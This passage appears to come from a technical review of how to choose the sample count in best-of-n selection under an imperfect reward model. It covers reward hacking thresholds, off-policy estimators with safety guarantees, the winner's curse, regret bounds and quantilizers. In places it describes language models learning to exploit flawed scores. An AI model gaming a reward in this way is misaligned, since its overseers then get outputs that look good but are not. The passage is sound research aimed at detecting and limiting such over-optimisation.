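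Elvira and colleagues warn that this approximation ignores the quantity being averaged, and for best-of-n that matters a great deal. If all the wrong answers are in the lower half of the reward model's ranking, even eight effective labels give an accurate estimate at n = 256. If instead the wrong answers are exactly those in the top 0.1%, best-of-256 succeeds only 77% of the time. But a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of including none of the wrong ones, and the user would then have no reason to suspect a problem at any n.

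Labels are equally scarce among the highest-scoring samples when the reward model is good, so a small effective sample size is not itself a sign of reward hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* gives an example from training rather than best-of-n, using a small language model that plays Wordle. The effective sample size of the games logged from an honest version rounded to 0% of the log for every version that had learned to exploit a flawed score, and was only 3% for the version that genuinely improved the most. The study used a single random seed.

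### Estimating best-of-n from one label per prompt

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of choosing answers would do, using data collected under another. Standard methods need the probability of each answer under the model that wrote it, which users of a paid interface often can't see. Schweisthal and colleagues don't need these probabilities because the best-of-n weight depends only on an answer's rank. They estimate the rank by drawing extra answers to the same prompt and scoring them with the reward model. These extra answers don't need true rewards, whereas Khalaf and colleagues need a true reward for every answer.

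The weight also has an exact form when answers tie. Let F be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the labelled answer, and F⁻ the share that score strictly lower. The top score of n answers falls at the labelled answer's level with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, compared with F − F⁻ for a single answer. Dividing the first by the second gives

w = (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻).

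This never exceeds n, and it equals 1 if all answers get the same score.

Schweisthal and colleagues compute the weight of a labelled answer from K extra answers to the same prompt. Among all the ways to choose n − 1 of the extra answers, they find the share in which the labelled answer ranks above all of those chosen, and multiply it by n. This weight is right on average whenever K is at least n − 1. Estimating the labelled answer's percentile from the K answers and raising it to the power n − 1 would give a biased weight. With K = 511 and n = 256, the weight is 256 if the labelled answer ranks first among the 512, about 128 if it ranks second, about 64 if it ranks third and about 0.5 if it ranks tenth.

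The same pool of extra answers works for every n, so the user generates and scores it only once. A small pool adds noise but no bias. In a synthetic test at n = 256, a pool of 256 extra answers gave a variance 34% above that of an unlimited pool, and a pool of 4,096 reduced the excess to 2%. Generating the pools takes substantial compute, though. The GSM8K experiment used about two million extra answers, 511 for each of 3,973 problems.

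To make the estimate more precise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a predictor of true reward, fitted on separate data. Each prompt then contributes

v + w·(y − ŷ),

where y is the true reward of the labelled answer and ŷ is its predicted reward. The term v is the average predicted reward of the winner over all subsets of n answers from the pool, including the labelled one. The average of these contributions over prompts is their estimator, BoN-DR, in which DR stands for "doubly robust".

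In an example with n = 2, a prompt has four answers whose predicted rewards, in order of score, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Only the third answer is labelled.

1. Of the six possible pairs, the second answer wins one, the third wins two and the fourth wins three, so v = (0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9)/6 ≈ 0.73.
2. The labelled answer beats two of its three possible rivals, so w = 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33.
3. If the labelled answer is right, the contribution is 0.73 + 1.33 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 1.27. If it is wrong, the contribution is 0.73 − 1.33 × 0.6 ≈ −0.07.

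Neither number is a possible success rate, but only the average over many prompts has to be sensible.

A wrong predictor doesn't bias this average. On average, v is the predicted reward of the best-of-n winner, and the correction w·(y − ŷ) is the winner's true reward minus its predicted reward. Adding them cancels the prediction and leaves the true reward. If the predictor gives 0.8 for every answer and best-of-n achieves a true reward of 0.6, the correction averages −0.2, which brings the average estimate to 0.6. Estimators of this type are called doubly robust because they remain valid if either the weights or the predictions are right. Here the weights are right on average by construction, so the predictor affects only the estimate's precision.

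In the synthetic test, Schweisthal and colleagues used the 24 possible answers described earlier, 4,096 labelled prompts, and a predictor that overrated the eight bad answers by 0.4. The table compares using the predictor alone (the "plug-in" estimate) with BoN-DR. Coverage is the share of 300 repetitions in which a 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

| n | Estimate | Absolute bias | Interval width | Coverage |
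|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Plug-in | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | BoN-DR | 0.001 | 0.052 | 95% |
| 256 | Plug-in | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | BoN-DR | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94% |

The plug-in estimate is wrong by 37 percentage points at n = 256, though its interval is less than half a point wide. BoN-DR's interval is 46 points wide, which is very imprecise but enough to detect the 39-point fall in this example.

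Without the predictor, one can average w·y over all prompts, without dividing by the sum of the weights. Schweisthal and colleagues call this BoN-IPW. On GSM8K at n = 256, its intervals were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as BoN-DR's. BoN-DR probably doesn't need a good predictor to get most of this improvement. With 4,000 labels and a 90% success rate, BoN-IPW's standard error at n = 256 is about 17 points, and predicting 0.9 for every answer would reduce it to about 5. But a bad predictor can make the estimate less precise. In the synthetic test at n = 256, BoN-DR's interval was 0.455 wide, compared with 0.377 for BoN-IPW.

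The method also works with preference labels, which record whether a person preferred the first of two independently drawn answers to the second. If both answers came from the reference model, applying the same weight to the first answer gives an estimate of how often people would prefer the best-of-n answer to a single answer.

### Two rules for choosing n

Schweisthal and colleagues compare two rules for choosing the number of samples, n, from the grid 1, 2, 4, ..., 256. Value Maximization picks the n with the highest estimated true reward. With enough labels, it finds an n as good as the best in the grid, even if the predictor is wrong.

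Safe Improvement looks at the estimated gain over a single answer, Δ(n) = f(n) − f(1), and subtracts a margin for error:

lower bound(n) = estimated Δ(n) − c · (standard error of the estimate).

Safe Improvement picks the n whose gain over n = 1 has the highest lower bound, or n = 1 if no lower bound is above zero. The lower bound is the estimated gain minus c standard errors. Suppose the estimated gain is 5 points at n = 8, with a standard error of 1.5, and 7 points at n = 64, with a standard error of 4. Value Maximization picks 64 because its estimated gain is higher. With c = 2.3, the lower bounds are about 1.6 and −2.2, so Safe Improvement picks 8.

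The multiplier c has to account for eight comparisons with n = 1. For a single comparison, c = 1.64 would limit the risk of a false lower bound to 5%. If the eight errors were independent, the chance of at least one false bound would then be 34%, and getting it back down to 5% would take c ≈ 2.49. In fact the errors are correlated, because all the estimates use the same labels and pools. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore compute c from the data with a multiplier bootstrap:

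1. Give each prompt a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and use the same number for every n.
2. Multiply each prompt's deviation from the average gain by its random number, and compute the resulting error at each n in units of its standard error.
3. Record the largest of the eight errors.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and set c to the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

All eight lower bounds then hold at once with a probability of about 95%, including the one for whichever n the rule picks. This gives the "no-harm guarantee" that the true reward of the chosen setting is at least that of a single answer with probability at least 1 − α − o(1). Here α is 5%, and o(1) is an error that shrinks to zero as the number of labelled prompts grows. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit the risk for any particular number of labels. It also applies only to the average over prompts,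 so best-of-n can still make the answers to some prompts worse.

### Harm and gain on school mathematics

For GSM8K, Schweisthal and colleagues revealed one true reward for each of 3,973 problems, chose n, and measured accuracy on the separate test problems. They repeated this 100 times with different revealed answers. The table gives the average gain over n = 1 in percentage points. The harm rate, in brackets, is the share of repetitions in which the chosen n did worse than a single answer.

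| Scorer | Reference model | Plug-in, highest estimate | BoN-DR, Value Maximization | BoN-DR, Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Gemma-2-2B | +4.84 (0%) | +4.51 (0%) | +3.98 (0%) |
| Older | Llama-3.2-3B | +0.33 (0%) | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| Older | Qwen3.5-4B | −0.28 (100%) | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Newer | Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 (0%) | +22.91 (0%) | +20.57 (0%) |
| Newer | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 (0%) | +15.07 (0%) | +14.12 (0%) |
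| Newer | Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 (0%) | +2.91 (0%) | +2.23 (0%) |

Safe Improvement helps where selection is dangerous. For Qwen with the older scorer, where the best setting is n = 1, it reduces the harm rate from 73% to 14% and the average loss from 0.82 to 0.19 points. Where selection is useful, its gain is 0.5 to 2.3 points smaller than that of Value Maximization.

A harm rate of 14% is well above the 5% guaranteed in the limit. At n = 256, the 3,973 labels gave only about as much information as 25 would, and BoN-DR's 95% intervals contained the true value just 75% to 90% of the time. The cause is probably the problem in the earlier example with the top 0.1% of answers. When a sample misses the rare wrong answers with large weights, the estimate is too high and the interval too narrow, so even a cautious lower bound can be positive for a harmful n.

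When the grid included n = 512, the effective sample size fell to about 10, and Safe Improvement's harm rate rose from 14% to 33% for Qwen and from 12% to 24% for Llama. Users can avoid much of this risk by leaving out values of n at which the effective sample size is very small, and they should choose the grid before looking at the estimates.

BoN-IPW with Safe Improvement reduced the harm rate to 1% for Qwen and zero for Llama. But its wide intervals made it far too conservative with the newer scorer, where Qwen gained 0.38 points instead of 2.23 and Llama gained 8.86 instead of 14.12.

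The plug-in estimate's intervals never contained the true value from n = 4 onwards, yet it gave a higher average gain than Value Maximization with BoN-DR in all six cases. Its typical error at n = 256 was also smaller in all six. The plug-in's bias on GSM8K was nearly the same at every n, so it had little effect on which n looked best. In the synthetic test, the predictor overrated the same answers as the reward model, so the bias grew with n. When Schweisthal and colleagues increased that overrating from 0.4 to 0.6, the plug-in chose n = 256 and lost 38 points on average, while Safe Improvement with BoN-DR gained 6.7 of a possible 7.1. The best argument for the correction is that a user can't tell which of these situations applies without true rewards for high-scoring answers.

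"Few labels" here means few per prompt. The experiment used nearly 4,000 true rewards to choose n, and more to fit the predictor on another 3,500 problems.

### The best-looking n tends to disappoint

Value Maximization is subject to the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that unbiased estimates don't prevent it. Here the curse also affects the choice of n, because the estimates for large n are the noisiest and so the most likely to be far too high. For Qwen with the older scorer, the median n chosen by Value Maximization with BoN-DR was 64, although no selection at all would have been best.

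Suppose best-of-256 and a single answer both succeed 90% of the time. With 4,000 labels, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about 5 points at n = 256 and is almost exact at n = 1. Best-of-256 looks better half the time, and when it does, its estimate is on average about 4 points too high. The user then generates 256 answers per prompt for no improvement.

The same problem arises in prompt tuning. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 11 language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They compared candidate prompts and other settings on a set of questions and reported the winner's score on those same questions. Across the four combinations of subject and tuning method, that score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. The score correctly indicated whether tuning beat the default in only 109 of 176 comparisons.

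Their alternative repeatedly splits the questions in half, uses one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. It was right 167 times. The comparison somewhat favours this method because the reference value is defined by the method's own rule, which spreads weight over several candidates instead of picking one. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points therefore comes from the difference between the rules.

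The exaggeration can be much larger when there are few labels and many attempts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, the final score exceeded accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Choosing among nine values of n leaves less room for luck. But a user who also tries several reward models, token temperatures and values of λ on the same labels faces a similar risk, and Safe Improvement's lower bounds don't cover those extra choices.

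More cautious rules did not improve the final result in these loops. One rule chose a version using half the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Its final result was 1.6 points (standard error 1.2) below that of keeping whichever version looked best. Caution is most useful when a bad choice can do real harm, as with Qwen and the older scorer.

Splitting the data doesn't help if the error comes from a wrong model rather than from noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* points out that a model that hardly changes when fitted to different data gives the same wrong prediction on both halves. The plug-in estimate has this weakness, and only true rewards for the kind of answers that best-of-n selects can reveal the error.

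### Which answers to label

A user who is still collecting labels can do much better by choosing which answers to label than by labelling ordinary ones. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) find that accuracy depends heavily on how the data were collected. They say that collecting data mostly on high-reward options reduces variance but may leave out options that matter for the policy under evaluation. For best-of-n, labelling only the winners at n = 256 would give a good estimate at n = 256 but a poor one at n = 1.

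A mixture avoids both problems. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, explains that if a fixed share of the sample comes from the distribution of interest, no weight can exceed one divided by that share. The user could therefore take a ninth of the labelled answers from the winners at each of the nine values of n in the grid, from best-of-1 to best-of-256. No weight would then exceed 9 at any of these values, and 1,000 labels would have an effective sample size above 250 at each, compared with 8 at n = 256 for 1,000 labels on ordinary answers. The mixture is less precise at n = 1, where 1,000 ordinary labels have an effective sample size of 1,000.

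After choosing n, the user can check it most directly by collecting fresh labels on the actual winners. Each of these labels has full weight in the estimate, so 31 labelled winners of best-of-256 provide about as much information about that setting as 4,000 labelled ordinary answers. With 400 fresh labels and a success rate near 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and the estimate avoids the winner's curse because those labels were not used to choose n.

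## Can the threshold be located from the proxy score alone?

Proxy scores contain no information about where true reward starts to fall, so a user without true rewards has to assume something about the reward model's errors to locate the threshold. Several theorems give a value of n or λ under such an assumption. That value can depend heavily on the assumption, and checking the assumption requires true rewards.

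### Two worlds with the same scores

Two cases can share the same reference model and reward model but differ in how true reward relates to the proxy score. In the first, an answer's true reward equals its proxy percentile, so m(u) = u. In the second, m(u) = 1 − u. Percentiles are uniform in both, so the user sees the same answers and scores for any number of samples n. But in the first case f(n) is n/(n+1), so the best n is as large as possible, while in the second f(n) is 1/(n+1), so the best n is 1.

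Knowing the distribution of true reward wouldn't help either, because it is uniform between 0 and 1 in both worlds. Aminian and colleagues assume the same distribution when they convert both rewards to percentiles. The missing information is how the proxy and true rewards are related.

A rule that uses only scores must treat both worlds alike. The safest choice is n = 3, which gives 0.25 less true reward than the best setting in each world. No such rule can guarantee a smaller loss, even by choosing n at random, because the losses in the two worlds always add up to 0.5.

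The argument also works for a good reward model. The one in the second world is far-fetched because it ranks every pair of answers in the wrong order. Suppose instead that m(u) = u, except that the top-scoring 1% of answers are worthless. The reward model then misorders only about 2% of pairs, and the scores look exactly as they do in the first world. But f(n) = n/(n+1) · 0.99^(n+1), which reaches its maximum at both n = 9 and n = 10.

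Proxy scores alone do limit how much accuracy best-of-n can lose compared with a single answer. In the worst case, all answers below some score percentile u are right and all those above it are wrong, so a single answer succeeds with probability u and best-of-n with probability uⁿ. The largest possible loss is 25 percentage points at n = 2, 47 at n = 4 and 65 at n = 8.

### What weak assumptions justify

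Most users would at least assume that their reward model orders pairs of answers better than a coin toss. When answers are either right or wrong, this guarantees that sampling a second answer raises the success rate, but a third can lower it. For example, if the right answers are those the reward model scores between the 45th and 60th percentiles, the success rate is 15% with one answer, 15.75% with two and 12.5% with three.

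A much stronger assumption is that m never decreases, as when the error is independent and normal. This assumption justifies generating as many answers as the user can. Justifying a finite n above 2 requires an assumption about how large the errors are or where they occur.

### Choosing n from the size of the error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on the regret of best-of-n. Regret is how far its average true reward falls short of a comparator's. The comparator is some better way of answering that the user would like to match, such as picking at random from the best tenth of the reference model's answers. Besides R, the top of the scale on which both rewards start at 0, the limit depends on two numbers:

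- The reward error ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's answers.
- The coverage C measures how rare the comparator's answers are under the reference model. Each answer has a ratio, its probability under the comparator divided by its probability under the reference model, and C is the average ratio over the comparator's answers. For the best tenth, C = 10. A higher C means worse coverage.

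(C is also the mean square of the importance weights from the previous section, with the comparator in place of best-of-n.) Up to constant factors, and provided that n is at least of order C·ln(R/ε),

regret ≲ R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + ε·√n.

The first term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as under the reference model, so errors that are rare among ordinary answers can be common among winners. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the winner's average error is at most ε√(n²/(2n−1)), where n²/(2n−1) is the mean square weight for best-of-n and never exceeds n. The winner's average error approaches this limit only if the reward model's errors are concentrated among the top-scoring answers.

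With the unknown constants set to 1, the sum of the two terms is smallest at

n = (2·R·C·ln(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3).

A second theorem uses the uniform coverage C∞, which is the largest ratio instead of the average:

regret ≲ R·e^(−n/C∞) + ε·√n, which suggests n ≈ C∞·ln(R/ε).

Here n depends on the error only logarithmically. This version suits tasks with right and wrong answers. If a share p of the reference model's answers is right and the comparator picks among those at random, both kinds of coverage, C and C∞, equal 1/p. For open-ended text, C∞ can be exponentially larger than C.

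### A worked example

Suppose that the proxy reward is the percentile u, so R = 1, and that the comparator picks at random from the best tenth of answers, so both kinds of coverage are 10. The actual error is ε = 0.05. It could arise in at least two ways:

- Concentrated errors: true reward equals u, except that the top 0.25% of answers are worthless.
- Spread-out errors: true reward is 0.913·u for every answer.

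The table shows the n a user would choose if they assumed the correct error, half of it, or twice it. The limit on regret is calculated from the assumed error, and the last two columns give the true reward the user would get.

| Coverage used | Assumed ε | Chosen n | Limit on regret | True reward, concentrated errors | True reward, spread-out errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.025 | 206 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
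| Average | 0.05 | 113 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.1 | 60 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Uniform | 0.025 | 37 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Uniform | 0.05 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 23 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Changing the assumed error by a factor of two changes n by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9 with average coverage, but by only 20% to 30% with uniform coverage. The choice of theorem matters more, since it changes n almost fourfold at the same ε. The constants also matter, since the chosen n would double if the constant in the first term of the average-coverage limit were 3 instead of 1.

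Even the correct ε doesn't determine the best n. When errors are concentrated, true reward peaks at 0.904 for n = 19 and n = 20, so choosing n = 113 loses about 16 points. When errors are spread out, sampling more answers always helps. The theorems' guarantees hold even for the worst arrangement of errors compatible with ε, and the user's actual errors may be much less harmful. Uniform coverage does well in this example partly because harmful answers are rare enough that 30 draws are fairly safe.

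Huang and colleagues also prove that tuning n can't eliminate all of the loss. For every n, there is a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, even with good coverage. Their pessimistic alternative to best-of-n achieves a regret of order √C·ε, and no rule can guarantee a better order. If ε is 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, so the difference can be substantial. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the n at which over-optimisation begins may be impossible to know in practice, particularly for individual prompts.

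### Choosing λ from the size of the error

For soft best-of-n, Aminian and colleagues prove a limit with three terms. With both rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ √ε_λ · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2·ln(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + ln(C_true)/λ.

C_proxy is 1 divided by the share of the reference model's answers that get the highest proxy reward, and C_true is the same for the true reward. The "tilted error" ε_λ is

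ε_λ = (1/λ) · ln E[e^(λ·(true reward − proxy reward)²)],

averaged over the reference model's answers. For λ near zero, it is the mean squared error, and as λ grows, it rises towards the largest squared error of any answer. Stricter selection therefore increases the first term and reduces the third. The best λ for this limit balances the two and generally has to be found numerically. The pool size n appears only in the second term, which always shrinks as n grows, so this limit can't identify a best n.

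Aminian and colleagues compute the best λ for an example in which answers are either right or wrong. The reference model is right 5% of the time, the reward model gives full marks to 5% of answers, and n is 256. The best λ is 1.9 when the reward model is wrong about 5% of answers, 1.8 when it is wrong about 15%, and 4.1 when it is wrong about 50%, so the best selection is strictest for the least accurate reward model.

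The last two cases can't occur, because if 5% of answers are right and 5% get full marks, the reward model can be wrong about at most 10% of answers. The first case is possible, but the recommended λ is a poor choice. With an error rate of 5%, half of the answers with full marks are right, compared with under 3% of the others. Always picking an answer with full marks would therefore succeed about 50% of the time. With λ = 1.9, soft best-of-n picks one only about 26% of the time and succeeds about 15% of the time.

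This happens because the limit is far too loose to guide the choice. Regret can't exceed 1 on this scale, but the limit is about 5.2 at λ = 1.9 and 9.3 for best-of-n. Minimising a limit that is always above 1 gives little information about where the regret is smallest. The problem is worse for long free-form answers, since the reference model may produce the top-scoring answer with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ or less, which makes √C_proxy at least ten billion. Aminian and colleagues searched a grid of λ values in their experiments and used a language model judge as the true reward.

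### Judging by win rate instead

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by the win rate against the reference model, judged by the true reward instead of the proxy, with ties counting as half a win. They consider this measure more realistic than average true reward because developers usually train reward models, and often evaluate language models, by comparing pairs of answers.

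Doubling every score, or adding a constant to it, changes the squared error but not the choices of best-of-n. Sriraman and Block therefore also replace the squared error with the pairwise error ε_pw, which is how often the proxy and true rewards disagree about which of two reference-model answers is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement.

Their measure of coverage sets a cap M on the ratio between an answer's probability under the comparator and under the reference model. The excess E_M is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above the cap:

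E_M = E_ref[max(ratio − M, 0)].

For the best tenth of answers, the ratio is 10, so E_M is zero for any M of at least 10. An intermediate step in their proof gives, for any M and up to constants,

regret ≲ (M + n)·ε_pw + E_M + e^(−n/M).

The theorem itself sets M = n/ln(1/ε_pw), which gives

regret ≲ n·ε_pw·ln(1/ε_pw) + E_M.

As before, the error term grows with n.

In the worked example, setting M = 10 in the intermediate formula gives a best n of 10·ln(1/(10·ε_pw)). With concentrated errors, the reward model misorders about 0.5% of pairs, so n ≈ 30. Assuming half that error gives n ≈ 37, and assuming twice that error gives n ≈ 23. With spread-out errors, the pairwise error is zero, because multiplying every true reward by 0.913 doesn't change the order, and the formula correctly sets no upper limit on n. The pairwise error therefore separates two cases that have the same squared error,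 but it doesn't measure where in the ranking the mistakes are. If the misordered 0.25% of answers were excellent ones with the lowest scores, ε_pw would again be 0.5%, but drawing more answers would always help.

Best-of-n does much better under the win-rate criterion. Sriraman and Block prove that no rule based on samples and scores can guarantee regret of lower order than the minimum over M of M·ε_pw + E_M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves this bound up to a logarithmic factor. It also needs close to the fewest possible samples, because even with a perfect reward model, matching a comparator that makes good answers M times as likely takes roughly M draws.

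This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results. The difficult cases for average reward involve rare answers with large rewards, which have little effect on the win rate. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent up to a constant factor, and Huang and colleagues also find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

Which criterion is better depends on how bad the worst answers are. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, and the reward model ranks these answers at the top but orders all others correctly. The model then misorders only about 0.2% of pairs. With n = 100, the selected answer still beats an ordinary one about 90% of the time, but nearly one selected answer in ten is disastrous. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't limit the loss in average true reward. For a system that gives medical advice, average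 true reward seems the better criterion, provided it reflects how much harm a bad answer does.

The analysis also extends to win rates against another model, as in the AlpacaEval benchmark, which compares a model's answers with a strong rival's. The error term is then multiplied by the largest ratio of the rival's probability for an answer to the reference model's probability for the same answer. This factor could be enormous for long answers from a much stronger rival.

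In both analyses, reward hacking still occurs when n is too large. The favourable result for best-of-n assumes that somebody has already found the right n.

### Which of these quantities can a user measure?

When answers are either right or wrong, coverage is easy to estimate because it is 1 divided by the reference model's success rate. If 10% of 400 labelled answers are correct, the estimated coverage is between about 8 and 14. For open-ended text, the user can define the comparator as the best tenth or the best hundredth of answers, which fixes the coverage at 10 or 100. Data cannot determine this choice, which depends on how ambitious the user wants to be.

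Annotators can measure the reward model's pairwise error by comparing random pairs of answers from the reference model, but their own mistakes inflate the result. If the reward model misorders 10% of pairs and annotators choose the worse answer 25% of the time, the two will disagree on 30% of pairs. The user can correct for this only if they know how often annotators are wrong. Published benchmark accuracies require no new annotation, but they may not apply to the answers of the user's own model.

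Realistic pairwise errors are also too large for the theorem. If the reward model has independent normal error with the same variance as true quality, it misorders exactly a quarter of all pairs. With the constant set to 1, the error term n·ε_pw·ln(1/ε_pw) then exceeds 1 for n ≥ 3, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even though true reward rises with every additional answer.

Measuring the squared error requires true rewards on the same scale as the proxy. This is possible if the reward model outputs a probability that the answer is right, but not if it outputs an arbitrary score. The largest error of any answer, which ε_λ approaches under strict selection, can't be measured because a sample will usually miss the rarest answers. Of the quantities in these limits, only C_proxy can be estimated from the scores alone, by counting how many answers share the top score.

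A user who collects true rewards to measure the error can instead use them to estimate f(n) directly, without unknown constants or worst-case assumptions. The theorems are more useful beforehand, for deciding which values of n to test. If about 10% of answers are right and ε is between 0.025 and 0.1, uniform coverage suggests an n between 23 and 37. A user with few labels could reasonably stop the grid at n = 64, because the estimates for larger n are the least reliable.

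## Is it better to change the selection rule than to tune it?

Best-of-n returns the top-scoring answer in the pool whatever n is, but other selection rules may not. Some spread the choice over several high-scoring answers. In theory, these rules can clearly beat best-of-n even when n is optimal, but experiments so far show little gain. Others change the ranking by adding information that the reward model lacks, and the evidence for them is better. All these rules have their own parameters, and setting them well usually requires true rewards.

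Hedging means choosing an action that does tolerably well across the different ways the proxy may be wrong, even if another action would be better with a perfect proxy. A smaller n is one such hedge, and Khalaf and colleagues describe HedgeTune as a hedging framework. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the general problem as a formula. Let the true reward be U + I, where U is the proxy reward and I is everything the proxy misses. The designer doesn't know I, but does know that for ordinary answers it averages at least −k. The safest rule S then solves

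max over S of min over I of E_S[U + I].

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as one answer to this problem for AI systems in general. It takes a trusted distribution of actions, ranks the actions by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For language models, the trusted distribution is the reference model's distribution of answers.

Suppose that each answer has a hidden cost of zero or more, which the proxy ignores. The quantilizer picks any given answer at most 1/q times as often as the reference model does, so

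expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the reference model.

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of an ordinary answer, no matter which answers are costly. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on cost.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the idea with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible may end up with the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. This is less of a problem for best-of-n than for a new kind of agent, because the user has already accepted the reference model as a source of answers.

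Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it returns any given answer at most n times as often as the reference model does. If one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers is disastrous, best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 both return a disastrous answer at most 1% of the time. The quantilizer gets more proxy reward for the same risk, with a mean percentile of 0.95 compared with 0.91. But if q is raised so that the mean percentiles match, best-of-10 has the lower KL divergence, at 1.40 compared with 1.70.

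Sriraman and Block arrive at the same rule from their analysis of win rates. Their variant of best-of-n draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Up to constants, its regret is at most

E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N,

with the pairwise error ε_pw and the excess E_M from the previous section. Only the last term contains N, and it shrinks, so drawing more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the user now has to tune M, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the dominant method where this property isn't needed.

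The guarantee is much weaker for repeated choices. If an agent uses best-of-4 at each of ten turns, a particular harmful sequence of actions can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely as under the reference model. Choosing once among four complete attempts would make it at most four times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

The guarantee also depends on the part of the reward that the proxy leaves out. Carey proves that a quantilizer has the best guarantee when this part has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily bad. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee.

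Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. On all three tasks, they beat systems trained to maximise the flawed reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than imitating the human demonstrations on one task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Those two included a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

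*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that the benefits of limiting optimisation in this way won't outweigh the drawbacks, because it restricts everything an agent does. This objection is weaker for best-of-n. Beyond the hacking threshold, stricter selection makes the answers worse, so limiting it there doesn't reduce their quality.

### Pessimism with a cutoff

InferenceTimePessimism, proposed by Huang and colleagues, gives each answer a weight that rises in a straight line with its score above a cutoff:

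w = max(0, (r − c)/β).

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, scaled so that the highest possible score would always be accepted.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or a fresh one if none is accepted.

Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 1, the cutoff is 1.67 and the answers get 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% of the total weight. With β = 4, they get 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%. Above the cutoff, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as in soft best-of-n, where a single huge score can dominate.

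The rule maximises average proxy reward minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared changes in the answers' probabilities. This penalty suits the problem because the squared error of the reward model and the chi-squared divergence together limit how far the selected answers can be overrated. Up to constants, the regret is at most

√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β,

where ε is the root-mean-square error and C is the coverage. The best β is ε/√C.

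In the previous section's example, ε was 0.05 and C was 10, which gives β ≈ 0.016. If the top 0.25% of answers are worthless, pessimism achieves a true reward of 0.91 with a very large pool, while best-of-n peaks at 0.90 and falls towards zero as n grows. If the errors are instead spread evenly over all answers, pessimism levels off at 0.86, while best-of-n approaches 0.91. Pessimism also needs many samples, since the theorem requires about 450 answers when its constants are set to 1.

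True reward can still fall as N grows under the rule that Huang and colleagues call "scaling-monotonic". They explain in a footnote that performance may decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't drop below that level.

The main experiment doesn't settle whether pessimism beats a tuned n. Using Phi-3-Mini as the reference model, Huang and colleagues compared pessimism at its best β with best-of-8,192. On GSM8K with the OASST scorer, pessimism raised accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. Pessimism was ahead in eight of 12 combinations of task and scorer, often by less than the margin of error. But almost any moderate n would also have avoided the loss caused by using 8,192 samples. Sriraman and Block write that optimally tuned best-of-n mostly did better than pessimism in practice, in accuracy or in the number of samples. Yu and colleagues also say that it's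 hard to beat a tuned n with pessimism. Block is an author of all three papers, so these judgements don't come from a rival group.

Larger gains are possible in theory. The table gives the best true reward for each rule on the two profiles used earlier, with unlimited samples for the quantilizer and pessimism. The proxy reward is the percentile.

| Rule | Profile u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1 | Profile u − ½u²⁰ |
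|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.68 (n = 12) | 0.75 (n = 8) |
| Pessimism | 0.75 (β ≈ 0.02) | 0.77 (β ≈ 0.05) |
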